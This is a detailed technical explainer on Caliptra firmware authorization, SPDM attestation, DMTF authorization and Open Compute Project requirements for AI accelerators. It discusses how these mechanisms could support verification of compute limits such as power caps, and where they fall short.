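The checks described so far apply in both modes, but they cover only Caliptra's own firmware. In passive mode, Caliptra does not block any other firmware. The 1.0 specification from CHIPS Alliance left updates, protection and recovery to other parts of the platform to keep Caliptra small and easy to adopt. Each stage of the SoC's firmware checks the next using keys and rules the vendor has chosen. Caliptra will verify a signature for the SoC on request, but acting on the result is left to the SoC.

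In subsystem mode, Caliptra must approve the MCU's firmware before that firmware can run. The server's management controller sends the chip Caliptra's firmware, the SoC manifest and the MCU's firmware, in that order. Caliptra's ROM checks the first item as described above. Caliptra's runtime firmware then checks the signatures on the SoC manifest. It writes the MCU's firmware into memory that the MCU can't yet access, hashes it there, and compares the hash with the one in the manifest. If the hashes match, Caliptra sets a *GO bit*, a bit in a register that also drives a wire. The MCU's ROM waits for this signal before it jumps to the new firmware.

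The MCU fetches the remaining images and passes them through Caliptra's hashing circuit. The vendor can have the MCU's firmware read Caliptra's reply or the GO bit and then start the image, or have the wire control a circuit that keeps the image from running until the signal arrives. Only the second option still works if an attacker has taken over the MCU's firmware.

| Firmware | Passive mode | Subsystem mode |
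|---|---|---|
| Caliptra's own | Caliptra checks and can block it | Same |
| Vendor's platform controller | The SoC's ROM checks it under the vendor's rules | Caliptra checks it against the manifest and can block it |
| Other controllers, such as power management | Earlier SoC firmware checks it | Caliptra checks it; the vendor's logic must hold it back |
| Anything loaded before Caliptra's firmware | The SoC's ROM reports it to Caliptra | The MCU's ROM reports it to Caliptra |

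Even with a hashing circuit, the check depends on trustworthy MCU firmware. The CHIPS Alliance specification allows that firmware to write an image to its final destination while sending the same data to the circuit. Compromised firmware could send the approved image to the circuit and a different one to the power controller. Caliptra would then find the right hash and set the GO bit for the wrong code. A vendor could prevent this, for example by having hardware copy the data from a single locked buffer, but the specification doesn't require it.

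### The SoC manifest and its two commands

CHIPS Alliance added manifest-based authorization to Caliptra in version 1.2, initially with two commands that the SoC sends to Caliptra. The SoC delivers the manifest with `SET_AUTH_MANIFEST` and later uses `AUTHORIZE_AND_STASH` to check whether Caliptra approves a particular image. According to CHIPS Alliance, approval depends on whether the image's hash is in the manifest.

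In version 1.2, an image entry had only an identifier, some flags and a hash, and CHIPS Alliance says the hash to be compared comes from the request itself. An SoC could therefore submit a false hash, as it can with measurements. The arrangement is useful when the SoC submits true hashes and its vendor doesn't want to build a list checker. CHIPS Alliance leaves the vendor to build a secure environment for loading and running the firmware.

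The vendor and the owner each have a separate key pair for signing manifests, and each endorses its manifest key with the key it uses for Caliptra's firmware. A vendor could therefore let its GPU firmware team sign manifests without giving it access to the more sensitive Caliptra keys. The manifest keys should also be independent of any keys that the SoC's own root of trust uses.

The owner must sign the list of images. A flag in the preamble determines whether the vendor must sign it too. CHIPS Alliance's *SOC Manifest*, which defines the current format, is ambiguous about who controls that flag. The vendor's signature on the preamble typically covers the flag, which would give the vendor control, but according to the flag's description, Caliptra ignores vendor signatures when the flag is cleared. The sensible reading is that Caliptra always checks the vendor's signature on the preamble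 and ignores only the one on the list. If it ignored both, an owner could clear the flag and approve any firmware alone.

A manifest can list up to 127 images. The table shows the fields of each entry, with invented values for a new power-management image $P_2$.

| Field | Purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Image hash | SHA-384 hash of the approved image | $H(P_2)$ |
| Image identifier | The vendor's number for the image | 7 |
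| Component ID | Links the image to a component in the standard update protocol | 21 |
| Flags | Source of the image, whether to skip the hash check, which GO bit to set | Check the hash; GO bit 12 |
| Load address | Where the image goes for verification and execution | The power controller's memory |
| Staging address | Where the image waits during an update | A buffer elsewhere on the chip |

If bit 2 of an entry's flags is set, Caliptra doesn't compare the image's hash with the one in the entry, so it approves any image sent under that identifier. The 1.2 format had the same option under the name "Ignore Auth Check". CHIPS Alliance gives no reason for it, but it would be convenient during development or for data that differs from chip to chip. Whoever signs the manifest can use this flag to exempt the power-management image. Caliptra measures the manifest, so a verifier can compare that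 measurement with a manifest it has inspected. A treaty body would have to read the manifest's flags as well as the firmware's code.

### Example: a new power-management image

Suppose a GPU in subsystem mode is running power-management image $P_1$, and the vendor wants to replace it with $P_2$ without interrupting the customer's job.

1. The vendor compiles $P_2$, enters $H(P_2)$ in a new manifest, raises the manifest's own SVN from 3 to 4, and signs. The owner tests the release and signs too.
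2. The operator's update software sends the manifest and the image to the MCU using PLDM, a standard protocol for firmware updates.
3. The MCU passes the manifest to Caliptra, which checks the signatures and the SVN. If a check fails, the MCU reports this to the update software and $P_1$ stays in place.
4. The MCU puts the image at the staging address. Caliptra reads it from there and computes its hash $h$.
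5. Caliptra compares $h$ with $H(P_2)$. If they match, Caliptra authorizes the image and waits for the command to activate it.
6. When the command arrives, Caliptra sets GO bit 12. The vendor's logic and the MCU's firmware then load $P_2$ into the power controller and start it.

If someone has changed one byte of the image in transit, $h$ differs from $H(P_2)$ and Caliptra refuses to authorize the image. Caliptra also refuses if the operator writes a new image $P'$ with a higher power cap, because $H(P')$ isn't in the manifest. If the vendor has made its signature compulsory, the operator can't add $H(P')$ without that signature.

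Going back to $P_1$ is easier. The operator still has the old manifest, which lists $H(P_1)$ and carries valid signatures from both parties. Image entries have no version number of their own. Caliptra accepts the old manifest unless someone has raised the manifest's fuse counter to 4. Once the counter is at 4, Caliptra rejects every manifest with a lower SVN, whichever images it lists. A governing party that wanted to ban $P_1$ would have to make sure the counter was raised on each chip.

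The check also does not depend on what the code does. If the vendor and the owner both sign a version of $P_2$ with no power cap, that version passes. Caliptra enforces their decision, so a limit on power would hold only as long as at least one of the required signers refused to sign firmware without it.

### What the chip designer decides

CHIPS Alliance sets the checks on Caliptra's firmware, the format of the manifest, the order of the first three items, and the isolation of the MCU's memory until Caliptra has approved the MCU's firmware. A vendor who wants to use the Caliptra trademark for the subsystem must use the main hardware blocks unchanged. Outside the subsystem, the specification makes recommendations. It does state that no image may run before Caliptra authorizes it, but the vendor has to design the logic that enforces this.

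The designer therefore decides whether the power controller stays in reset until the GO wire changes, and whether the controller has any other way of loading code. The designer also decides how the chip responds to a refusal, for example by keeping the old image, running at a low clock speed or shutting down. Many large accelerators combine several small dies, called chiplets, in one package, and a single security controller may serve all of them. In that case the vendor also has to route the GO signals across the links between the chiplets.

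Some details of the manifest format aren't settled. For instance, the architecture specification requires the manifest to include each image's length, but the published entry has no field for it.

An auditor would therefore learn little from knowing only that an accelerator contains Caliptra 2.1. The auditor would also need to know which mode the chip uses, which controllers wait for a GO bit, and whether hardware or MCU firmware enforces the wait.

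### Vendor, owner and nobody else

The architecture specification gives each key descriptor a one-byte "Intent" field and defines two values for it, 1 for vendor and 2 for owner. The byte has room for more values, but a new one would have no effect unless the ROM also checked that party's signature. In the CHIPS Alliance ROM specification, the descriptors cover only the manufacturer's keys and use the byte that might have held the intent for the version number. Adding a regulator as a third signer would mean changing the ROM code, which nobody can alter once the chip is made, although either existing role can pass to another party.

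When an owner sells an accelerator, the buyer needs to replace the owner hash. This is awkward with fuses, because a different hash would require changing some bits from 1 back to 0, which fuses don't allow. The 2.1 ROM therefore has a command, `INSTALL_OWNER_PK_HASH`, that lets the SoC give Caliptra an owner hash before the firmware loads. The ROM also provides services for what CHIPS Alliance calls Device Ownership Transfer: signature checks, random numbers, and keyed hashes made with a secret that stays the same across firmware updates.

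With these pieces, the vendor's boot code could keep a record of the current owner in ordinary storage, protected by a keyed hash that only this chip can compute. At each boot, it would check the record and install the hash of the owner's public key. To transfer the chip, it would verify a signed request and write a new record. The ROM specification lists the tools but has no rule for who must approve a new owner, so the vendor's boot code has to supply one.

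OpenTitan, another open-source root of trust, does have such a rule. OpenTitan's *Ownership Transfer* requires either the chip's creator or its current owner to endorse the new owner's keys. A rule like this would let a vendor transfer a chip without the current owner's help, which is useful if the owner has gone bankrupt and lost its keys. But if the current owner can also approve a transfer alone, the vendor can't prevent a sale to a buyer it would have refused. A regulator tracking accelerators across borders would care a great deal about which signatures a transfer needs.

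Ownership transfer may also involve erasing the chip's secrets. The command `ZEROIZE_UDS_FE` overwrites the unique device secret, the field entropy or both by setting every fuse bit to 1. Erasing the field entropy gives the chip a new owner-level identity. Erasing the unique device secret destroys the identity that the vendor certified at the factory, so a regulator could no longer verify that the chip was the one on its register.

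### Debug unlock

A debug key lets its holder bypass the signature checks by changing code in memory after the chip has verified it. In subsystem mode, Caliptra's ROM controls debug access. During manufacturing, access requires only a secret 256-bit token, which the ROM hashes and compares with a value in the fuses.

On a production chip, the engineer requests one of up to eight debug levels, and the ROM replies with the chip's identifier and a 48-byte random number. The engineer signs both, along with the level, using an ECDSA key and an ML-DSA key. The ROM checks that the hash of the two public keys matches the one stored for that level, then checks both signatures and unlocks the level. Because the signatures cover the identifier and the random number, the signed reply works only once and only on that chip.

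Each unlock level has its own stored hash, so a vendor could give a large customer the keys to a low level and keep the keys to the higher ones. The vendor decides what each level unlocks. In passive mode, the SoC is responsible for the whole unlocking procedure.

An unlocked chip can't sign reports with its production identity, but its GPU may still be able to compute. If a power limit is enforced only through GO bits, an owner with the right debug keys could remove the limit and keep using the chip. If someone outside the chip withholds work, network access or a licence until the chip sends a valid report, the owner could still unlock it, but it would then fail attestation and wouldn't receive what was withheld.

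## SPDM and the reporting of measurements

SPDM defines the messages that let another party read and check an accelerator's report. The *requester*, usually software on the host CPU or the server's management controller, asks for the report, and the *responder*, in this case the accelerator, provides it. The requester can check the report itself or pass it to a verifier elsewhere, such as a cloud customer or a regulator.

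### The exchange, message by message

A new connection normally starts with three pairs of messages. The requester sends `GET_VERSION`, and the responder lists the SPDM versions it supports. DMTF recommends that the requester pick the newest version they have in common. The requester then sends `GET_CAPABILITIES` to find out which optional features the responder has. One field in the reply covers measurements, where 0 means the responder can't report any, 1 means it can report them unsigned, and 2 means it can also sign them. Finally, the requester sends `NEGOTIATE_ALGORITHMS` with a list of the hash and signature algorithms it knows, and the responder picks from the list.

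These messages are not yet signed, so an attacker on the link could have changed them. An attacker who deleted 1.4 from the responder's list of versions, for example, would make both sides fall back to 1.3 and its older algorithms. To detect such changes, each side keeps a *transcript*, a copy of the messages in order, and the responder later signs its copy.

Identity comes next. The requester sends `GET_DIGESTS` to get the hashes of the responder's certificate chains. If it already holds a chain with a matching hash, it can skip the download. Otherwise it fetches the chain with `GET_CERTIFICATE` and checks it up to a root certificate it trusts. Certificates are public, so an impostor could have sent a copied chain. The requester therefore sends a `CHALLENGE` with a fresh random number, or *nonce*, and the responder signs

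$$M = A \,\|\, B \,\|\, C$$

where $A$ is the first three pairs of messages, $B$ the messages about certificates, and $C$ the challenge and its reply without the signature. If an attacker had deleted 1.4 from the list, the requester's copy of $A$ would differ from the responder's, and the signature would fail.

| Request | What the requester gets | What it proves |
|---|---|---|
| `GET_VERSION`, `GET_CAPABILITIES`, `NEGOTIATE_ALGORITHMS` | Common version, features, algorithms | Nothing until a signature covers the transcript |
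| `GET_DIGESTS` | Hashes of certificate chains | Nothing by itself |
| `GET_CERTIFICATE` | A certificate chain | That the vendor or another authority certified this key |
| `CHALLENGE` | A signature over the transcript | That the responder holds the private key now, and that nobody altered the earlier messages |
| `GET_MEASUREMENTS`, signed | Measurements and a signature | That the holder of the key reported these values in answer to this request |

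A requester may skip the challenge, since a signed measurement report also shows that the responder holds the key. DMTF still recommends at least one successful challenge first, because a measurement request clears the transcript that covers the certificate messages.

### Inside a measurement report

Suppose an accelerator reports the hash of $P$, its power-management firmware, under index 3. A requester that speaks SPDM 1.4 asks for it with these fields:

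| Field | Bytes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Version and message code | 2 | 1.4, `GET_MEASUREMENTS` |
| Attributes | 1 | Signature wanted; hash instead of raw data; current values |
| Measurement wanted | 1 | Index 3 |
| Requester's nonce | 32 | $N_1$ |
| Certificate slot | 1 | 0 |
| Context | 8 | Zeros, or a note that the responder must send back unchanged |

The request is 45 bytes long. The requester would use an index of 0 to ask how many measurements the device has, and 255 to ask for all of them. The attributes also let the requester ask for the values that will apply once a pending update takes effect.

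The reply contains one or more *measurement blocks*. Each block has an index, the format of the measurement, its size and the measurement itself. In DMTF's format, the measurement starts with a type code, which indicates what was measured, such as firmware or configuration data, and whether the value is a hash or raw data. The reply ends with the responder's nonce, room for vendor-specific data, the requester's context and the signature. With a SHA-384 hash and a conventional 96-byte ECDSA signature, the reply in this example is 201 bytes long.

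Settings are better reported as raw values than as hashes. If the accelerator reports a power cap of 700 watts as raw data, a verifier can read the number. With a hash, the verifier has to know every acceptable configuration in advance and compare the hash with each one. The requester can ask for raw data, but the responder may send a hash instead, for example because the data is confidential.

The signature covers the *measurement log*, which contains the measurement requests and the replies. A requester can therefore ask for ten blocks one at a time and request a signature only with the last, and that signature will cover all ten. The last reply can also include a warning that an earlier value has since changed.

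### Why a replayed report fails

Suppose the accelerator runs the approved firmware $P$ on Monday. The verifier sends the request $q_1$, which contains the nonce $N_1$. The accelerator answers with $r_1$, which contains $H(P)$, and the signature

$$\sigma_1 = \text{Sign}_k(q_1 \,\|\, r_1)$$

where $k$ is the chip's private key. The owner keeps a copy of the whole answer.

On Tuesday the owner loads $P'$, a version with a higher power cap. The verifier sends a request $q_2$ with a new nonce $N_2$. An accurate reply would contain $H(P')$, so the owner intercepts the request and sends back Monday's $r_1$ and $\sigma_1$. The verifier puts its own copy of $q_2$ in front of the reply and checks $\sigma_1$ against $q_2 \,\|\, r_1$. Since $q_2$ contains $N_2$ and $q_1$ contained $N_1$, the signature doesn't match and the verifier rejects the report. The owner can't produce a matching signature without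 $k$.

This depends on the verifier choosing a new nonce for each request. If it used $N_1$ again on Tuesday, in an otherwise identical request, Monday's answer would pass. DMTF's text says the requester "should" choose a random value, which is a recommendation; a requirement would use "shall". A request for an unsigned report contains no nonce. A regulator who relies on a host computer to query the chip would have to supply the nonce and check the signature personally, because the host could otherwise choose a nonce for which it already has an answer.

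The nonce shows that the signature is new, but the hashes may be older. A device can declare that it recalculates its measurements for every report, or that it may return values from its last reset. In the second case, the requester has to reset the device to get new hashes. If someone changed the power firmware in memory after the reset, a freshly signed report could still contain the old hash.

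### How Caliptra signs the report

In a typical design, the SPDM responder is firmware outside the Caliptra core, for instance firmware on the MCU in subsystem mode. When this firmware receives a request for a signed report, it assembles the reply, hashes the log and sends the hash to Caliptra's DICE Protection Environment (DPE). The DPE signs the hash with a leaf key and returns the signature, so the private key never leaves Caliptra.

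Caliptra receives only a hash of the log, so it can't check the values in the measurement blocks. An attacker who controls the responder firmware could put $H(P)$ in a block while $P'$ is running, and Caliptra would sign the reply. The verifier can detect this by comparing the block with the leaf certificate, in which Caliptra lists the measurements it recorded itself. The certificate would contain $H(P')$ instead of $H(P)$. This comparison doesn't help if the boot code gave Caliptra a false hash.

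SPDM 1.2 and later can carry Caliptra's certificates without special treatment because they fit what DMTF calls the alias certificate model, in which a permanent device key certifies keys made on the chip. Caliptra's leaf key changes with the firmware, so the requester needs a new certificate chain after an update. SPDM helps by requiring that, once new code has taken effect, the responder ignore or reject any request outside an encrypted session until the requester starts again with `GET_VERSION`.

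### What the device maker chooses and who judges

A device can comply with SPDM and still be unable to report any measurements. DMTF requires only the three opening exchanges, error replies and a way to ask again when the responder needs more time. Certificates, challenges, measurements and encrypted sessions are all optional. A buyer who reads "supports SPDM" on a data sheet still has to find out which messages the device answers and whether it signs its measurements.

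The maker also decides what to measure. DMTF imposes no requirement on the scope, type or format of indices 1 to 239. Index 3 could be power firmware on one accelerator and a boot loader on another, and a third vendor could leave the power firmware out altogether. Only two higher indices have fixed meanings:

- Index 253 is for a *manifest*, which describes what the other indices contain.
- Index 254 is for the *device mode*, which includes the debug state. DMTF advises against trusting a device in a debug mode that could expose its keys or let someone modify its firmware.

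Even the manifest has no common format. The vendor or the standards body named in the header defines its contents. The Open Compute Project's SPDM profile narrows some of these choices for data-centre hardware.

The requester, or the verifier behind it, judges the result. In DMTF's measurement procedure, the requester checks the signature and compares the values with the ones it expects. SPDM doesn't supply those expected values, and it has no message for telling the device whether it passed. An accelerator running $P'$ can send a valid SPDM reply that contains $H(P')$, and it will keep computing even if the requester rejects the measurement.

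This design lets requesters apply different rules. One cloud operator might reject an old firmware version on the day a flaw becomes public, while another allows it for two more weeks during an upgrade. The design also avoids relying on the device to act on its own rejection, since the firmware that failed the check might be the firmware that has to carry it out. Someone outside the device has to act instead, for example by disconnecting the device from the network.

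### Sessions and confidential virtual machines

Cloud computing has the most developed example of withholding something until a device sends a good report. This example relies on SPDM's *secure sessions*, in which the two sides encrypt or authenticate their messages.

To open a session, the requester sends `KEY_EXCHANGE` with a temporary public value $g^a$. The responder replies with $g^b$ and a signature over the transcript. Each side combines its own secret number with the other's public value to get $g^{ab}$, which an eavesdropper can't feasibly compute, and derives the session keys from it. The requester then sends `FINISH` to confirm that it has the same keys. The responder can also require a certificate and signature from the requester to authenticate it. Two devices that have shared a secret key since manufacture can use that key instead of certificates.

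A requester may ask for unsigned measurements inside a session. The session keys show the requester that the reply came from the device, but the requester can't prove this to anyone else, because it holds the same keys and could have forged the reply. A remote regulator would still need a signature.

PCIe, the standard link between a CPU and an accelerator, uses SPDM sessions to set up *Integrity and Data Encryption* (IDE), which encrypts the packets on the link and adds a code that reveals any change to them. The host sends the IDE keys to the accelerator through one of these sessions. The link hardware then encrypts ordinary traffic at full speed, without wrapping each packet in an SPDM message.

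The *TEE Device Interface Security Protocol* (TDISP) covers the next problem, which is how to attach an accelerator to a confidential virtual machine. A virtual machine is a simulated computer that a cloud customer rents. In the confidential kind, the CPU encrypts the machine's memory so that even the cloud operator can't read it. The CPU also keeps devices out of that memory, so an accelerator can't work on the data directly until the customer's machine accepts it. The procedure is roughly as follows:

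1. A trusted component on the host checks the accelerator's identity over SPDM, opens a session and sets up IDE.
2. The host assigns the accelerator, or a slice of it, to the virtual machine and asks it to lock its configuration.
3. The virtual machine receives the accelerator's certificates and measurements, along with a description of the locked interface. It checks them itself or asks a verification service to do so.
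4. If the virtual machine accepts the accelerator, the trusted component tells the accelerator to start, and the CPU opens the private memory to it.
5. If someone later changes a locked setting, the interface goes into an error state and stops handling the confidential data.

Here SPDM provides the evidence, while TDISP and the CPU control access. The customer decides whether to withhold its own data from the accelerator. This works because the customer wants to avoid a tampered accelerator. A customer who wanted to run a forbidden training job would accept an accelerator with its limits removed, so a regulator couldn't rely on TDISP unless it also controlled the check in step 3.

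### What versions 1.1 to 1.4 added

SPDM 1.1 added encrypted sessions and mutual authentication, according to DMTF's *SPDM 1.4 Features* (2025). Version 1.2 added alias certificates and support for the Chinese national algorithms SM2, SM3 and SM4. Supporting these algorithms might make SPDM easier to use in an agreement that includes China.

Version 1.3 of SPDM is the most relevant to monitoring. It lets a requester subscribe to events, so the device can notify the requester when a measurement changes. This could help catch an owner who runs bad firmware between two checks, but the device sends events only inside a session, and an owner who controls the host can close it. Version 1.3 also lets a requester fetch a log of the values that went into a cumulative register. A verifier needs such a log to interpret Caliptra's update history in PCR3.

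SPDM 1.4 added three algorithms meant to withstand attacks by quantum computers: ML-DSA and SLH-DSA for signatures, and ML-KEM for agreeing on session keys. With ML-KEM, the requester sends a temporary public key, the responder uses it to encrypt a random secret, and the requester decrypts the secret with its private key. A device that supports several signature algorithms can now keep a separate *bank* of up to eight certificate chains for each algorithm.

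The new signatures are much larger. A signature with ML-DSA-87, the strongest version of ML-DSA, takes 4,627 bytes, which increases the 201-byte reply in the earlier example to 4,732 bytes. According to DMTF, SPDM 1.4 has no hybrid mode, so the two sides must choose either a conventional signature or a quantum-resistant one. Caliptra's firmware checks, however, require both. To avoid depending on one algorithm, a verifier could query the device twice over separate connections, if the device supports both kinds of signature.

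Adoption of SPDM 1.4 will take time. DMTF's reference code, which NVIDIA includes in its Linux driver, supports the new quantum-resistant algorithms, but DMTF has left the remaining 1.4 messages to future releases. In October 2025, five months after version 1.4 came out, DMTF published another revision of version 1.3, which has none of these algorithms.

### What the formal analyses found

Cas Cremers, Alexander Dax and Aurora Naska, of the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in Germany, analysed SPDM with Tamarin, a program that takes a model of a protocol, a security property and a description of the attacker, and searches for a proof that the property holds or an attack that violates it. The attacker in their model can read, drop, change and insert any message, but can't break the cryptography.

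Cremers, Dax and Naska (2023) analyzed SPDM 1.2.1 in *Formal Analysis of SPDM*. The only earlier public security analysis was a three-page section of a DMTF white paper. They found SPDM's sequence of possible states more complex than that of TLS 1.3, the protocol that secures most web traffic. They split SPDM into four models. One covered attestation, and the other three covered setting up a session with certificates, with pre-installed public keys, and with a shared secret key. They used the Tamarin prover to prove the main security properties of each model. But a real device may support all of these modes at once, and they couldn't determine from the separate models whether an attacker could combine them.

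Cremers, Dax and Naska (2024), in *Breaking and Provably Restoring Authentication*, put everything into a single model with 71 rules. They expected it to be secure, but Tamarin found an attack. It works against a responder that supports both certificates and shared secret keys:

1. The attacker starts a session in certificate mode. The responder authenticates itself but doesn't ask who the attacker is. Both derive the same session keys, as in any normal exchange.
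2. The attacker sends `PSK_FINISH`, the closing message of the shared-key mode, in place of `FINISH`. It computes the check value in this message from the keys it has just derived.
3. The responder stores the keys of both modes in the same place and doesn't remember which mode it is in. It finds that the check value is correct and concludes that the other side knows the shared secret key.

The attacker now has a session with a responder that treats it as a trusted partner, although the attacker never knew the secret. Cremers and colleagues carried out the attack on DMTF's reference code. DMTF registered the flaw as critical, with a severity of 9.0 out of 10, and released a patch about two months after receiving the report.

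With a simple fix, the responder records how the session began and rejects a closing message from another mode. DMTF changed the standard and the reference code, and Tamarin proved that the corrected model has the properties the researchers set out to check.

The attack let an outsider pose as a trusted host, but it didn't let anyone forge a device's signature on its measurements. One of the properties proved for the corrected protocol is *measurement integrity*, which means that the measurements a requester receives are the ones the device sent. This property holds even if the device sends a false hash.

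The proof also applies to version 1.2 with the fix, so it doesn't cover the events, additional keys and new algorithms of later versions. Cremers and colleagues also pointed out remaining weaknesses. SPDM lets vendors define their own requests, and a badly designed one could break most of the security guarantees. The researchers also consider the rules for installing certificates too lax, and note that version 1.3 added more ways to install keys. A governance feature might well start out as a vendor-defined request, which would need its own analysis.

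### Authorization by a third party's credential

DMTF's Authorization Specification (DSP0289), which lets a device check a sender's permission, is a finished standard. DMTF's *All Published Versions of DSP0289* lists version 1.0.0 with a date of 8 December 2025.

The basic design appears in slides that predate the final release, so details may have changed. According to DMTF (2025), a device must have between one and eight permanent credential slots. Each credential has a policy that defines which operations it can authorize, such as installing a certificate or activating new firmware. A request for a protected operation carries a tag made with the credential's key. In the draft that DMTF (2024) presented, this key is separate from the keys used to set up the session.

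A device could therefore require a credential from someone other than its vendor or owner. For example, the vendor could put a regulator's credential in slot 2 at the factory and set the policies so that only this credential can authorize firmware activation. The owner could still send the accelerator a new power-management image, but the accelerator would not activate it without a tag from the regulator. The vendor would not need to add a third signer to Caliptra's ROM.

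For this to work, someone must fill the slots, either in a trusted environment such as the factory or with authorization from a credential already on the device. DMTF planned a way to clear slots, so the regulator's credential would last only if the owner had no permission to remove it. The slides describe a policy for each credential, and a regulator would probably want a rule requiring both the owner and the regulator to approve. Without such a rule, either the owner could act alone or the regulator could install firmware against the owner's wishes, which few buyers would accept.

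The check also applies only to requests sent to a running device. When an accelerator in subsystem mode starts from cold, the server's management controller delivers the firmware before any SPDM responder is running on the MCU. An owner could therefore cut the power and deliver a different image at the next start, and Caliptra's signature checks would be the only safeguard. The vendor would have to prevent this separately, for instance by recording the regulator's approval and checking that record at every boot.

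Alan Sill, who manages a computing centre at Texas Tech University, forwarded DMTF's announcement to a group concerned with trust in academic computing. In *FOr consideration by TAGPMA*, Sill (2025) suggested discussing the standard in connection with equipment that several organisations operate in one data centre. Those organisations agree to share control. According to the announcement, a device that supports authorization also needs updated SPDM messages, so an accelerator with an older SPDM responder would need new firmware before it could require a credential.

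## Open Compute Project requirements, reference values and audits

DMTF leaves most of SPDM optional, so two accelerators can both comply with it and still report different things, or nothing at all. The Open Compute Project (OCP) requires the options that data-centre operators need. It has no legal power over chip makers, but engineers from Google, Microsoft and Facebook helped write its attestation requirements, and companies that buy so many servers can refuse hardware that doesn't meet them.

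### What OCP requires of a device

Palmer (2023), in *Attestation of System Components v1.1*, sets out the rules for attestation between a server and the devices inside it. Every device must have a hardware root of trust that nobody can alter, a unique identity from a secure facility, and secure boot. It must also answer the server's requests for measurements. For devices that use SPDM, OCP's profile replaces several options with duties:

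| Feature | SPDM | OCP profile |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Any | 1.2 or later |
| Certificates and signed challenges | Optional | Required |
| Measurements | Optional | Required |
| Signature on the measurements | Optional | Recommended |
| Age of the measurements | May date from the last reset | Fresh for every report |
| Installing the owner's certificates | Optional | Required |
| Format of the evidence | The vendor's choice | One of two standard formats |

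The entry on signatures is odd, because Palmer's summary says that devices must supply signed measurements. Buyers should explicitly require signed measurements, since a remote verifier can't rely on an unsigned report.

The manufacturer must also explain in a statement how the device meets the requirements. It must disclose whether the chip generated its own unique device secret or received it from factory equipment, which could have kept a copy.

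OCP is more specific than DMTF about what to measure. The measurements must include everything that affects the device's security, such as code, configuration and debug settings. They must leave out run-time settings that have no effect on security, because each harmless change would otherwise make the report fail. This rule suits a cloud operator, but it could exclude settings a regulator wants to see. For example, raising an accelerator's power cap doesn't make the accelerator easier to attack, so a vendor following the rule might leave the cap out of the report.

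Buyers can also look for a badge. *Platform Security Overview* (Andersen and Edery, 2021), an unfinished draft, describes three levels. Bronze covers the core features of secure boot and attestation. Silver adds secure updates and recovery, and the vendor must show customers its source code. Gold requires the vendor to publish the code and obtain formal certification.

### Checking a report against reference values

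A verifier needs a list of expected hashes. The vendor can publish them in a signed file called a *Concise Reference Integrity Manifest* (CoRIM). The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, is still drafting the format. An entry in the file can give a component's vendor, model, firmware version, security version number (SVN) and hash.

The device sends its measurements in an *Entity Attestation Token*, another IETF format. The Open Compute Project's *OCP Profile for IETF Entity Attestation Token* requires four fields: the verifier's nonce, the debug status, an identifier for the profile, and the measurements. The measurements use the same layout as the CoRIM, so a verifier can compare the two entry by entry. They can also include a "journey" hash, which records a component's update history much as Caliptra's cumulative registers do. Optional fields can give the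 locations of the CoRIM and any audit reports.

The verifier combines the token and the CoRIM using an *appraisal policy*, a set of rules about what to accept. The documentation for an open-source firmware stack for server security chips, OpenPRoT's *Attestation*, describes the procedure. Applied to the power-management firmware $P$, it might go like this:

1. The verifier checks the token's signature, the certificate chain and the nonce.
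2. It fetches the CoRIM and checks the vendor's signature on it.
3. It looks for the reported hash in the CoRIM.
4. It applies the operator's policy, which in this example requires an SVN of at least 6 and a closed debug port.

Suppose the CoRIM lists the current release $P$, with SVN 7, and an older release $P_0$, with SVN 5 and a known flaw. The owner has also made a modified image $P'$, and secure boot has failed to stop it. The debug port is closed in all three cases.

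| Check | Running $P$ | Running $P'$ | Running $P_0$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature, chain and nonce | Valid | Valid | Valid |
| Hash in the CoRIM | $H(P)$ is listed | $H(P')$ is missing | $H(P_0)$ is listed |
| SVN of at least 6 | 7 | Not needed | 5 |
| Result | Pass | Fail | Fail |

The vendor's list is enough to reject $P'$, but $P_0$ is a genuine release, so only the operator's policy excludes it. Another operator could set the minimum at 5 and accept the same report.

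A dishonest device could direct the verifier to a false CoRIM that lists $H(P')$, so the verifier has to check the CoRIM's signature with a key it already trusts. The key doesn't have to belong to the chip vendor, since OpenPRoT also names platform integrators as possible suppliers of reference values.

Palmer also allows a weaker method, in which the server accepts whatever a device first reports and checks later reports against it. This method needs no reference values from the vendor. But if the device was running $P'$ when it first reported, it would keep passing with $P'$ and start failing once someone installed $P$.

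### Who acts on the result

The verifier's result has no effect until someone acts on it. OCP's attestation requirements list the possible responses to a failed check: admit the device anyway, repair it, isolate it or disable it. Whoever builds and runs the platform chooses the response, and can even admit devices that can't attest at all.

Andersen and Edery describe a strict arrangement in which the server's own root of trust, either a separate security chip or its management controller, holds each device in reset, requests its measurements, and releases it only if they satisfy a policy. For an accelerator, the server can keep just the PCIe connection in reset while the accelerator's small processors start up and respond. OCP recommends that devices be ready to respond within 15 seconds of receiving power. An accelerator running $P'$ would then never connect to the host, so nobody could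 send it work.

Some devices can't attest while in reset. The server can let them start before collecting their measurements, or its management controller can forward requests from a remote verifier. A device with bad firmware may run for a while before anyone notices.

Each of these arrangements protects an operator from tampered hardware, but an operator who wanted to run $P'$ could add $H(P')$ to the policy.

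### Managing and recovering accelerators

OCP has also written requirements for accelerators in particular. Blocker, Bodner and colleagues, in *OCP GPU & Accelerator Management Interfaces*, give the minimum that a GPU card must support so that large cloud operators can manage it without special work for each vendor. The authors work at NVIDIA, Microsoft and Google, so they represent both the seller and the buyers. In version 0.5, a card must provide:

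- signed and fresh measurements over SPDM;
- a standard way to query and update its firmware;
- temperature and power readings every second;
- a reset control and an adjustable power cap.

Boards with several GPUs have their own management controller, which offers similar functions over a network connection. The server's management controller can repeat the attestation at any time, not just when it first detects the device.

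The operator sets the power cap in this list. If a treaty limited power to 500 watts, for example, the accelerator's firmware would have to refuse any higher value from the operator's software. A verifier would have to check the firmware's hash, because reading the current setting wouldn't show whether the operator could raise it later.

The OCP documents are not fully consistent. Version 0.5 accepts SPDM 1.1, while the later attestation profile requires 1.2. It also lists a different elliptic curve for signatures (P-521) from the one the evidence token requires (P-384), so an accelerator that complied fully with both would have to support both curves. Later editions may have resolved these differences.

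*Secure recovery* deals with devices that can no longer start. For example, if the power fails halfway through an update, secure boot will reject the half-written image, which could leave an accelerator unusable. OCP therefore requires that a secure-boot failure not make a device unrecoverable, according to *Setting the Security Standard* (Lagar-Cavilla, 2022). The usual remedy is to load a recovery image. Andersen and Edery arrange the server's components in a hierarchy that determines which component may recover which. The top level is the minimum set of components that must still work for someone to repair the rest remotely, usually the management controller and any separate security chip.

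Recovery gives a chip another way to receive firmware, so it needs the same checks as an ordinary update. If it skipped the SVN check, an owner could deliberately damage the current firmware and then use recovery to install $P_0$. Andersen and Edery require that recovery not leave a device less secure than a standard update would allow.

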